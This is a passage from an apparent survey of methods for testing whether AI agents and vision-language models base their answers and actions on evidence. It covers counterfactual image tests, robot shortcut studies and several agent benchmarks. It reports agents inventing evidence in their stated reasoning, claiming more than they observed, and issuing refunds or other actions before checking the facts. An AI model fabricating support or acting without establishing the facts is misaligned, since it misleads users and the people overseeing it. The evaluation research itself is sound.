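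Removing only the object in question is more revealing. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's pixels, the models still answered that it was present 67–94% of the time. Some of these answers are defensible, because the shape of the black patch can still identify the object, such as a baseball glove. Blacking out a rectangle around the object, which hides its outline, lowered the figure to 44–84%.

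The counterfactual test used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the correct answer was always "no". The resulting 117 pictures were checked by hand. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-VL-4B still answered "yes" 27% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63%. They were most likely answering from the rest of the scene. These are fairly small models, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

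Evaluators can't rely on a model to indicate when visual evidence is missing. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer, but six of the seven models never chose it when given a completely black picture.

Counterfactual tests can also hold the image fixed and change the text. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gave models medical images, each with a short record, and asked whether the images were authentic or AI-made. When the record's "Source" field named an AI editing tool, accuracy on authentic images fell by 61.1% on average. On one set of chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to zero.

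On fake images, the same label often raised accuracy, even though many models were poor at spotting these fakes from the image alone. If every label in a test set were true, a model that relied on the labels would appear to be good at detecting fakes.

The models may not have been wrong to rely on the label. A doctor would take such a note seriously, and the prompt asked for a decision based on all the evidence. Chiu and colleagues describe the explicit label as an upper-bound stress test, and a vaguer label, "AI-preprocessed", had a weaker effect. The experiment measures whether a model follows the image or the label when they conflict. Following the label is a defect if the model's task is to judge the image. An insurer screening for forged scans would need a model to do this, since whoever forged the scan may also have written the record.

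Their attempt to fix the problem has two lessons for evaluators. To test whether a field matters, they replaced its value with "Unknown" instead of deleting the field, so that nothing else about the input changed. They also found that telling a model to ignore the field is no substitute for removing the information. With that instruction, accuracy was as low as 1.8% on cases where the label had changed the verdict.

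### Making habit and evidence disagree

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations in which an object often sits in the same place. If the butter is in its usual place during a test, a robot that has learned to find it and one that has only learned its usual location will succeed equally often, but an evaluator can tell them apart by moving the butter.

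*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested for non-visual shortcuts with a coffee-making task. The robot had to grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identified either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The test used new combinations of instructions and layouts, but every object and position had appeared in training, so the robot already knew the movements. A random choice would be right half the time.

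| Correct object grasped | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. The red object was now at the top, but GR00T-N1.6 still moved down and reliably went to the wrong object. Its 5% score is stronger evidence of a shortcut than 50% would have been, because a robot confused by the new layout would have been right about half the time.

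Being-H0.5 instead tended to grasp whichever object was on top, so its 95% on "red" doesn't show that it identified the red object. An evaluator who tested only "red" would have ranked it first. π0.5 was close to chance and often stalled. The study suggests that the instruction pulled it down and the image pulled it up, cancelling each other out.

A robot that returns to an old location could be responding to the wording of the request or to a familiar scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed two tests to distinguish these causes. They used five tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and recorded where the gripper first closed. The first test swapped the requested object with another but kept the instruction, and the second kept the scene but requested a different object in it.

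| What guides the arm | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| Habit tied to the scene | The object's old place | The original task's location |
| Habit tied to the instruction | The object's old place | Where the newly requested object was in training |
| The current image | The object's new place | Where the newly requested object is now |

The first test, which moves the object, can show that a model has a habit but not which one, because both habits lead to the object's old location. Five of the six models went there almost exclusively. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In the second test, which changes the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the original task's location, so the new instruction made little difference. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been in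 training, and π0.5 usually did too. This looks like the same kind of shortcut as treating "red" as meaning "down".

A model that fails such a test may still be able to find the object. Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image π0.5's representation of the object's name attended to. When they moved a wine bottle, this attention moved with it, even though the arm usually goes to the object's old position in such tests.

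A further test blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm. It used a stricter count of successes because, in two of the five tasks, the moved object had landed in a spot that the model had learned from another task, so a robot could reach it by repeating a learned movement. Excluding those cases left 29 successful reaches out of 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from instruction to movement raised it to 64.

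So π0.5 was using the image, but habit usually overrode it. A method that strengthens the image route and weakens the habit route raised the rate of reaching the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6% in a larger test, without retraining. Knowing whether a model ignores the image or uses it but is overridden by habit helps a developer decide what to fix, but this kind of experiment requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial model available only through an interface, an evaluator could see only that the arm went to the wrong place.

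### When the shortcut is in the picture

The scene habit in Zhang and colleagues' second test is a visual shortcut, but blanking images cannot show that it is one. The evaluator has to remove the instruction instead, as Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did on four groups of LIBERO tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*.

| Success rate | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal only |
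|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed more than two thirds of the tasks without being given the instructions. In the LIBERO-Object group, it scored 98.2% without them and 98.4% with them. It did need the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same from task to task and only the instruction identifies the goal. In the other groups, the scene often reveals the task, so a high score there is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

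Fang and colleagues then gave the robots new instructions for familiar scenes. They recorded how often the robots touched the requested object and how often they touched the object from the original training task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of attempts and the original one in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. Recording both is good practice because a low success rate alone could mean that the new tasks were too hard, whereas a robot that competently completes the old task instead is repeating what it learned in training. When Fang and colleagues removed the original object from one group of scenes, average success on the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

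These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly follows the instruction to a remembered place. The difference may be because many of Fang and colleagues' instructions name objects that were only background in training or were absent from it. The model would have no remembered place for those objects and might rely on the scene instead. If so, the same model can have both shortcuts, and the instructions used in the test determine which one an evaluator finds.

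### From many attempts to one

Blind and counterfactual tests measure how much an agent's results depend on an input across many attempts, but they can't establish whether a particular attempt was grounded in that input. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the agent answers 80 correctly with images and 60 without, so it answers at least 40 correctly both ways. On any of those questions, the agent may have studied the image or ignored it when it was available. The blind run was a separate attempt, so it shows only that the agent could have answered correctly without the image.

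Getting a question right with the image and wrong without it doesn't prove that an agent grounded its answer in the image, because agents' results vary from run to run. In *VibePrevisBench*'s test without images, the average score hardly changed, but scores on individual tasks rose or fell by 5.5 points on average. Someone who looked at only one task could have concluded that the images helped or that they hurt.

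Changing an input can also shift a model's preference between answers without changing the answer it gives. Lan and colleagues measured how strongly the models favoured "yes" over "no" as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This averaged 4.56 for pictures that contained the object. Replacing the object reduced the average to 1.05, which still favoured "yes". A model that wrongly keeps answering "yes" after the swap may therefore have taken some account of the new object, but not enough to change its answer.

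Successes under normal conditions are the hardest to attribute, because habit and evidence usually lead to the same action. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes even when Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction, so the route through the image was sufficient. But when the object moved, the unmodified model mostly followed the habit, so either the habit or the image route could have produced any given success in the original scene. Similarly, in the hotel booking, a traveller has to check the trajectory to find out whether the agent looked at Room 2 before booking it.

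## Measuring whether the agent gathered the evidence it needed

An agent booking a hotel room may open a photograph to help it choose, although doing so doesn't book the room. Cognitive science calls this an epistemic action, in contrast to a pragmatic action, which directly advances the task. Kirsh and Maglio (1994) drew this distinction in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, a study of Tetris, a video game in which players rotate and slide falling blocks to fit them together. They argued that players make some of these moves to simplify the problem rather than to carry out a plan.

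*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. On a Rubik's Cube, turning one face changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only reveals a hidden side. An agent acquires evidence in the same way when it opens a photograph. It can also transform evidence it already has, for example by zooming in, or probe for evidence that doesn't exist yet. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of probing in which an agent can't see how stiff a beam is until a load bends it.

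Epistemic actions cost time and money, so they aren't always worth taking. Under the standard rule from decision theory, an agent should choose the action $e$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[V(I_e)] - c(e),$$

where $I_e$ is the information it would have afterwards, $V(I_e)$ is the expected value of the decision it could then make, and $c(e)$ is the cost of the action. The agent can also commit at once, at no cost. Suppose a sea view is worth €30 to the traveller. An agent that picks one of the three rooms at random gets the view a third of the time, for an expected €10, so looking at the photographs is worth up to €20. If the first room in the list has the view 75% of the time, booking it unseen is worth €22.50 on average, and looking adds at most €7.50. A reliable shortcut therefore weakens the case for looking.

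Liu and colleagues point out that an action alone doesn't show why the agent took it. An agent might open a photograph to check the view, or because it opens every link on the page. Most benchmark designers avoid the question of purpose by deciding in advance what the agent has to observe, then checking whether it did.

### Writing down the required evidence

Nam and colleagues wrote evidence checks, typically about three, for each of the 220 web tasks in *EVIDENT*. Each check has to be observable on the website's screens, necessary to justify an answer, and independent of any particular answer or route. A check counts as necessary if the answer would be a lucky guess when the agent had not verified that fact.

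In one task, the agent must find compact furniture for occasional guests. A good check is whether it identified a compact item suitable for sleeping. Whether it typed "sofa bed" into the search bar would be a bad check, because the agent could find a sofa bed another way or choose other furniture that guests can sleep on.

In the hotel task, the criterion "the agent saw the photograph of Room 2" has a similar fault, because it assumes that Room 2 is the right answer. "The agent saw the view from the room it booked" avoids this, and it still works if the hotel renumbers its rooms. Whether the agent must also look at the other rooms depends on the request. One photograph can be enough to book a room with a sea view, but the agent needs all three to book the room with the best sea view.

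A designer can also choose tasks in which, as with the decoys in WebStep, an agent that skips the evidence will probably get the answer wrong. *Era by Eon* (2026), which tests agents on simulated business software, requires the obvious answer to every question to be wrong. In its example, a customer's contract shows a credit of 0, but a remark in another system and a set of support tickets change the correct figure to 15%. The benchmark also requires each question to have exactly one correct answer, which suits a question about a contract better than a request for a recommendation.

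When the agent has to produce the evidence itself, the list can describe what the agent must be able to work out from that evidence. Gao and colleagues built a simulated laboratory in which a robot arm carries out 35 experiments, such as measuring the concentration of an acid, without a set procedure. One of their checks is whether the agent's valid readings are enough to determine the result, so any sound method can pass it.

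### Three nested rates on live websites

Nam and colleagues use their lists to split one success rate into three. For each task $t$, $s(t)$ is 1 if the final answer appears to complete the task, $e(t)$ is 1 if the agent observed all the required evidence, and $g(t)$ is 1 if the observed evidence supports the main claims in the answer. Over a set of tasks $T$,

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} s(t), \qquad \text{ESR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} s(t)\,e(t), \qquad \text{GSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t).$$

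The three measures are the task success rate, the evidence success rate and the grounded success rate. Each rate after the first adds a condition to the one before, so it can't be higher than that one. A vision-language model assigns the three values from the saved screenshots, and its labels matched human labels about 91% of the time.

The tests ran in May 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and three small open models. Of the small models, MolmoWeb-8B scored highest on grounded success in English.

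| | English TSR | English ESR | English GSR | Korean TSR | Korean ESR | Korean GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Gemini appeared to complete 61 of the 70 English tasks, but it had observed the required evidence in only 49, and that evidence supported its claims in only 39.

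Which agent looks better can depend on whether they are compared by task completion or grounded success. Claude completed seven more English tasks than GPT but had eleven fewer grounded successes. It also had fewer grounded successes than MolmoWeb-8B, which completed far fewer tasks. On the 150 Korean tasks, Claude was slightly ahead of GPT on grounded success too. The Korean tasks use different websites, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of language, but the English ranking may not hold on other sites.

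The gaps between the rates measure two kinds of ungrounded success. In what Nam and colleagues call hallucinated success, the agent never observed the required evidence. In claim-ungrounded success, it observed the evidence but claimed more than the evidence supported. For example, one agent looked at photographs of a recreation area and reported a child playing in the sand, which human annotators didn't find in the photographs. Across both languages, 12.7% of Gemini's attempts were hallucinated successes and 21.8% were claim-ungrounded.

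Claude's failures were more often of the first kind. On tasks that required the agent to infer unstated needs, 37% of its attempts were hallucinated successes, while Gemini's most common problem was claim-ungrounded success, at 31%. A developer would therefore want Claude to gather more evidence and Gemini to make fewer ungrounded claims.

*EVIDENT* has three types of task. In the first, the agent has to match everyday wording to a website's own terms. In the second, which Nam and colleagues call contextual, it has to work out what the user's situation implies, for instance that furniture for a small flat mustn't dominate the room. The third depends on visual details such as icons, colours or photographs. The agents did best on the first type, where they can often match words on the page. Gemini's English results on those tasks fell from 96.3% task success to 81.5% grounded success. The drop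 was larger on contextual tasks, from 81.0% to 42.9%, and on visual ones, from 81.8% to 36.4%.

GPT's English results don't fit this pattern. Its grounded success was highest on visual tasks, at 63.6%, and lowest on wording tasks, at 40.7%. There were only 21 to 27 English tasks of each type, so a few answers can make that much difference. In Korean, which had 50 tasks of each type, GPT's grounded success was 46% on wording tasks, 16% on contextual tasks and 20% on visual tasks.

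### Are grounded attempts just longer?

Nam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of an attempt and grounded success. Such a relationship could have meant that grounded success simply reflects persistence, because an agent that takes more steps sees more pages. In Korean, Gemini's successful attempts averaged 18.9 steps and its grounded ones 15.9, while Claude's successful attempts averaged 12.8 and its grounded ones 17.4.

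These averages understate the differences because the successful attempts include the grounded ones. With the grounded attempts separated out, Claude's Korean successes averaged about 6 steps without the required evidence and 18 with it, while Gemini's averaged about 28 without it and 17 with it. Claude seems to have answered early without looking, whereas Gemini seems to have searched for a long time, missed the evidence and answered anyway. Requiring a minimum number of steps would address only Claude's problem.

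Instructions didn't solve the problem either. When Nam and colleagues told Gemini not to rely on its internal knowledge, it succeeded less often instead of checking more. Its ungrounded successes in English fell from 31.4% of attempts to 22.9%, but its grounded successes also fell, from 55.7% to 48.6%. Adding examples of evidence-based browsing lowered grounded successes further, to 45.7%.

Even a grounded success doesn't prove that the answer depended on the evidence. An agent might remember that a course suits beginners, open the course's page, and then give the same answer it would have given without opening it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses the term "success provenance" for whether the information an agent acquired supported the scored result, and notes that a benchmark can verify an outcome without determining this. The three rates show that the evidence was on screen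 and agrees with the answer, but an evaluator still needs a counterfactual test to show that the answer depended on it.

### Evidence checks in a simulated building

On a live website, a model has to judge what a screenshot shows, but in a simulator, a program can work out what appeared in the agent's camera images from the record of every object and its position. *ROAM-Bench* uses this method for 250 tasks in 27 simulated interiors, including homes, offices and shops. A vision-language model controls a robot by choosing skills such as moving, looking, opening a cupboard or picking something up. The tasks include counting the mugs in a home, estimating the width of a gap and moving an object to another room.

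Three checks apply to each attempt. The outcome check, $A$, is 1 if the answer or the final state of the scene is correct. The required-evidence check, $N$, is 1 if the robot observed the necessary objects, searched the specified rooms and performed the necessary interactions. The stronger check, $S$, demands everything in $N$ and adds conditions meant to approximate sufficient evidence. For a question about a room's floor area, $N$ requires the robot to enter the room, while $S$ also requires usable views in at least three directions. The main score is strict success,

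$$T = A \times N,$$

so an attempt counts only if it is correct and has the required evidence.

| | Correct ($A$) | Required evidence ($N$) | Strict success ($T$) | Wrong despite passing $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2% | 83.6% | 69.2% | 27 of 170 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 67.6% | 46.8% | 44 of 142 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.4% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 45 of 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 37 of 78 |
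| People (100 tasks) | 84.0% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 3 of 73 |

Whenever people got the outcome right, they had also met the evidence requirements. GPT-6 Astra came close, with 10 correct attempts that lacked required evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had 38, almost half of its correct attempts.

The seven models tested had 206 such gap cases in total, but 106 of them came from one type of task, path integration. In these tasks the robot looks for two landmarks and then reports the direction from its final position back to its starting point. The harness supplies the robot's position and heading at the start and at the end, and these already determine the answer. A robot that skips the landmarks hasn't completed the task as assigned, but its answer is still grounded in evidence it received.

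Leaving out path integration changes the results for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol was then correct in 27.3% of attempts and strictly successful in 19.5%, which narrows the gap between the two measures from 15 points to 8. GPT-6 Astra was correct in 69.5% and strictly successful in 66.8%. Across all seven models, 100 of the remaining 1,540 attempts (6.5%) were correct without the required evidence.

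In 85 of those 100, the robot had failed to observe an object it needed to see. The largest group, 27 cases, involved questions about which object was nearest to another, where the agent chooses from a few candidates and can guess. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 17 such questions correctly, but it had missed at least one object it had to compare in each of the six.

In the counting tasks, an agent can give the right count without gathering all the evidence it needs. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported six mirrors after seeing only five. Kimi K3.1 Pro correctly reported four side tables and had seen all four, but it had never checked the steam room, which could have held a fifth. The required evidence for a count therefore has to include the places that could have held an object but didn't. If an evaluator lists only the objects, an agent that saw them all will pass even if it stopped searching too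 soon.

### Partial credit

Both benchmarks treat required evidence as all or nothing. An agent that finds five of six mirrors fails the evidence check, as does an agent that never leaves the first room. A recall score, the share of required items the agent observed, distinguishes the two.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, use recall to assess agents that answer questions about scientific papers. Each of their 102 episodes is a series of questions, or turns, and later turns build on evidence from earlier ones. Annotators marked which figures and tables each turn requires. If $E_{i,t}$ is that set for turn $t$ of episode $i$, $A_{i,t}$ is the set the agent accessed, and $y_{i,t}$ is 1 when its answer was correct, then

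$$\text{evidence correctness} = \frac{\sum_{i,t} y_{i,t}\,|E_{i,t} \cap A_{i,t}|}{\sum_{i,t} y_{i,t}\,|E_{i,t}|}.$$

Suppose three turns require two, three and one figures, respectively. An agent opens both figures for the first turn and one of the three for the second, and answers both turns correctly. It gets the third turn wrong. Its score is $(2+1)/(2+3) = 0.6$, and the third turn doesn't count whether or not the agent opened the figure.

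The formula ignores wrong answers, so it measures how well an agent's correct answers were supported, not how much evidence the agent usually finds. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1%, almost the same as two experts with doctorates in computer science (86.9%), although it completed only 39.6% of episodes and they completed 85.1%. GLM-4.5V scored 29.3%, so it reached its few correct answers mostly without the listed figures and tables, which is strong evidence that it was using memory or guessing.

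An agent can raise its recall by opening everything, so Dong and colleagues also report the number of tool calls in successful episodes divided by the smallest number that would have been enough. The experts' ratio was 1.01 and GPT-5.2's was 1.30. Grok 4.1 had a respectable recall of 80.1%, but it used about three times as many calls as it needed.

A recall score can also be above zero for an agent that did nothing. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* introduced MIRAGE, a set of 750 tasks in which an agent reviews Wikipedia edits, refund requests or forum posts. The first page often suggests the wrong decision, and the deciding facts are on other pages. For a task with $K$ required pages, investigation accuracy is

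$$\text{Acc}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{the agent visited page } k].$$

The reported experiments tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. On Wikipedia, where most tasks require three or four articles, six of the models scored exactly 29.5%. The starting page loads automatically and can be one of the required pages, so an agent gets roughly this score without opening anything else. Readers could therefore mistake hardly any investigation for a modest amount. An evaluator can prevent this by leaving the starting page out of the list of required pages, or by publishing the score of an agent that opens no other page.

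### Evidence the agent found but didn't use

Investigation accuracy counts a page as soon as the agent visits it, even if the agent misses the relevant sentence. According to *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, this often happens on the refund and forum tasks. Agents go past the first page and reach the relevant part of the site, but don't find the deciding fact in a customer's history or a user's past posts.

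The evidence for this is indirect. On the forum tasks, the models visited about 49% of the required pages on average, but their reasoning scored only 26.3% when a model judge compared it with the facts that should decide the case. That score covers logic as well as facts, so it doesn't isolate how often an agent overlooked something. MIRAGE's pages are text-only, so errors in visual perception can't be the cause.

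Giving agents hints about where to look helps separate their ability to find evidence from their ability to use it. On the refund tasks, hints raised investigation accuracy by 16.0 points and decision accuracy by 11.4 points. On Wikipedia, decision accuracy didn't change on average, and five of the eight models got worse. The paper's explanation is that agents struggle when the evidence contradicts a plausible first impression. But hints raised investigation accuracy on Wikipedia by only 3.2 points, so another possible explanation is that the agents had little new evidence to use. The results are consistent with both explanations.

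Agents that lack evidence sometimes invent it. A program extracted names, numbers and web addresses from the agents' stated reasoning, then checked them against the pages they had visited and the known facts of the case. It found fabricated content in 12.6% of 2,424 trajectories, and in 32.0% of GPT-5.1's trajectories on the refund tasks. The true rate could be higher, because the program can't detect an invented claim that contains no name or number, such as "the customer has complained before". It could also be lower if the program mistook some paraphrases for fabrications.

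Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured how reasoning changes with the evidence an agent holds. Their benchmark, SeekBench, covers text-based search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. At each turn, a language model judges whether the search results are clear and whether they are sufficient. The evidence level $E$ is 0 if they are neither, 1 if they are one or the other, and 2 if they are both. The judge marks a reasoning step as grounded only if the retrieved text supports every factual claim in it. For one attempt, the reasoning quality index is the share of grounded steps, which breaks down as

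$$\text{RQI} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\; P(\text{grounded} \mid E=k).$$

An agent can therefore score badly because it rarely holds good evidence, or because it doesn't use the evidence it holds.

At level 0, most of the agents grounded only 7–9% of their steps. The untrained model grounded 49% at level 1 and 64% at level 2. At the same two levels, ASearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search, grounded 50% and 55%, and Search-R1, another trained agent, only 10% and 14%. Yet the trained agents gave better answers than the plain untrained model. Prompting the untrained model with a few examples produced the highest overall index, 0.27, which implies that the prompted model took more than half of its reasoning steps while its evidence was poor.

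The index penalizes agents for planning aloud, because the judge marks a step such as "I should look up the winner" as ungrounded even though it contains no factual claim. This probably explains part of why every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps. The comparison between evidence levels is more informative than the absolute scores. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with level 2 evidence, compared with 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence.

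Shao and colleagues also let one agent answer from the evidence another had collected. When Search-R1 used the untrained model's evidence, it scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model did on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The untrained model had evidently collected useful evidence that it couldn't turn into an answer.

Robots show the same failure. In *ROAM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol got the outcome wrong in almost half of the attempts that passed the stronger evidence check, GPT-6 Astra in about one in six, and people in 3 of 73. In *EmbodiedLab*, the strongest agents had already taken enough readings to determine the result in about half of their failed runs.

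A follow-up experiment on 139 of the *ROAM-Bench* tasks helps explain why. The seven models answered the questions again with different evidence and no further exploration.

| Evidence supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What the model had originally | 45.2% |
| Plus all relevant images from its own attempt | 49.4% |
| Plus views of objects it had missed | 58.4% |
| A complete set of views from a reference route | 64.9% |
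| The same views with depth and camera position | 77.6% |

Reminding the models of what they had seen helped less than showing them what they had missed, so incomplete exploration was a bigger problem than forgetting. But even with a complete set of views, they got about a third of the questions wrong. The gain from depth data also shows a weakness in the stronger check, which reconstructs distances from the simulator's depth measurements, while the models work from ordinary colour images. Evidence that is sufficient for the evaluator's program may not be sufficient for the agent, which may explain some of the errors after $S$.

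### When the evidence rules are too strict

Suppose the hotel's home page says that every room faces the sea. An agent that reads this and books Room 2 has good reason for its choice, but it fails a check that requires it to have seen the view from the room. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may give too little credit to answers that combine observed evidence with reasonable common sense.

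They defend it by arguing that their tasks depend on details such as prices, availability and appearance, which a model can't verify from memory. This argument is convincing for prices, but less so for the level of the data analytics course that an agent recommended without checking, because a course's level seldom changes. A user would probably have lost nothing by following that recommendation.

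Nam and colleagues also tested whether their lists reflect one annotator's taste. Two people independently wrote evidence checks for 50 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the originals, and a third judged that the two sets required equivalent evidence for 48 of them. The third person also reviewed the original lists and found that 49 of the 50 met the criteria of being observable, necessary and independent of the answer. The lists are therefore reproducible, but not necessarily right. All the annotators worked from the same guidelines, so they could agree with each other and still require too much evidence if the guidelines are too strict.

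In one case, a human annotator and one model judge accepted an answer based on search results, while two other model judges required the agent to open the city's alerts page. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may miss other valid ways to support an answer, and suggest that future versions could mark some checks as optional.

Human attempts can help evaluators decide which evidence to require. In *ROAM-Bench*, all 84 correct human attempts met the required-evidence check, so that check doesn't seem to require more than competent people need. Only 70 of the 84 also passed the stronger check. Using it as the pass mark would have failed 14 attempts that had the right answer and the required evidence, and *ROAM-Bench* sensibly keeps it as a diagnostic. The experts in *EpiBench* opened only 86.9% of the listed evidence on the turns they got right, which suggests that some items were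 unnecessary or that the experts already knew what they contained. If people repeatedly succeed without a particular item, evaluators should ask them how they knew the answer, and make the item optional if they inferred the answer from other evidence they had seen.

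## Measuring whether evidence came before action

Agent C in the hotel example booked Room 2 and only then opened the room's photograph. An evaluator who checks a list of required evidence against the whole trajectory will miss the mistake in order, because the photograph is in the record. The problem rarely arises when the agent only gives an answer, since the answer comes last. But a booking, a refund or an email can come in the middle of an attempt, and the agent can collect the evidence afterwards. The agent can also look at the wrong item before it acts, for example by studying Room 3 and then booking Room 2.

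### A rule for supported actions

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give a precise rule for this. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, tests text-based agents that use tools to change records, for instance to issue refunds or submit documents. For each such action $a$, the designers list the set of facts $R(a)$ that justify it. Then

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

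A fact counts as established only if it appears in the task description or in something the agent has already observed, concerns the exact target of the action, and still holds when the agent acts. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts are the same. An agent that works from screenshots has observed a page only once the harness has sent the model the image, which can be later than when the page loaded.

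Lin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. The refund requires three facts: that C2 is a duplicate, that it currently qualifies for a refund, and that its amount matches the refund. Suppose an agent takes these three steps:

| Step | Event | Facts established about C2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads charge C1, which was $49.99 and qualifies for a refund | 0 of 3 |
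| 2 | Refunds $49.99 on C2, and the system reports success | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | Reads C2, which was a $49.99 duplicate and did qualify | 3 of 3 |

The agent refunded the right charge for the right amount, so its outcome score is 1. Its recall over the whole trajectory is also perfect, because it eventually observed all three facts. But it had established none of them when it issued the refund at step 2, so the refund is unsupported and the attempt fails. If the agent had read C2 before refunding it, the attempt would have passed.

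The order matters because C2 could have been a separate purchase for the same amount. In that case, the agent would have seen the same information before the refund and would presumably have refunded C2 anyway.

Actions can also produce evidence that later actions need. Suppose the refund returns the identifier R42, which the agent must quote in a notification to the customer. The agent has to wait for the refund to succeed and then copy R42 from the result. It fails if it sends the notification first or quotes the identifier of a different refund. In the trajectory above, a notification quoting R42 would meet this requirement, but the attempt would still fail because of the unsupported refund.

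### How often agents act too early

SafeActBench has 656 cases from six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in a harness associated with its own model family and in one shared by all five. In 131 cases, the agent has to gather evidence and then take exactly one action. The table shows how often agents first tried to act before finishing the required investigation, and how often they succeeded when they had finished it.

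| | Acted too early, own harness | Acted too early, shared harness | Success after full evidence, own harness | Success after full evidence, shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% | 97.7% | 93.2% |

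Agents therefore acted prematurely in 37.0–66.9% of the attempts in which they acted. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time. In one of the few remaining failures, GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct identifier for a bibliography and then submitted a different one.

Agents may finish investigating more often on easier cases, so the high success rates don't mean that agents would do equally well if forced to investigate fully. The premature-action rate is also strict. These cases require between six and seven reads on average, and an agent that skips one read counts as premature, just like an agent that skips them all.

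As a partial test of whether more investigation would help, Lin and colleagues added software that made agents list their open questions and cite evidence before acting. In the four configurations they tested on every case, success on single-action tasks rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen and from 60.3% to 66.4% for Claude, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% for GLM. On branching tasks with several actions, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with the software, possibly because it made them plan the whole workflow before seeing any results.

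An agent can also lower its premature-action rate by not acting. GLM acted too early in 66% of all single-action cases in its own harness and in 29% in the shared one. But the share of cases in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, and its success rate barely changed (32.1% and 31.3%). Evaluators should therefore report how often an agent never acted as well as how often it acted too early.

Refusing to act can be premature too. In another 175 cases, the agent should investigate and then leave everything unchanged. Agents stopped before completing the investigation in 21.7–62.9% of these cases. They did no damage, but they hadn't established a reason for refusing.

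These failures don't seem to happen because the models can't recognise a justified action. In 100 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues gave three configurations the complete evidence and a proposed action, and asked whether to allow the action. The same configurations also attempted the original tasks.

| | Correct judgment with evidence supplied | Success when acting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, shared harness | 95% | 52% |
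| GLM, shared harness | 97% | 28% |
| GLM, own harness | 99% | 33% |

Allowing the action was correct in all 100 cases, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. However, in a separate check, all three configurations also rejected all 24 invalid actions.

In a balanced version of the comparison, agents received a proposed action in both conditions and were scored only on their decision. The gaps were much smaller, mostly between 5 and 22 percentage points, and GLM in the shared harness did better when it had to find the evidence itself. The larger gaps in the original comparison therefore probably reflect the extra work of constructing the action and the stricter scoring, as well as the difficulty of finding evidence.

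### What agents do when a record is missing

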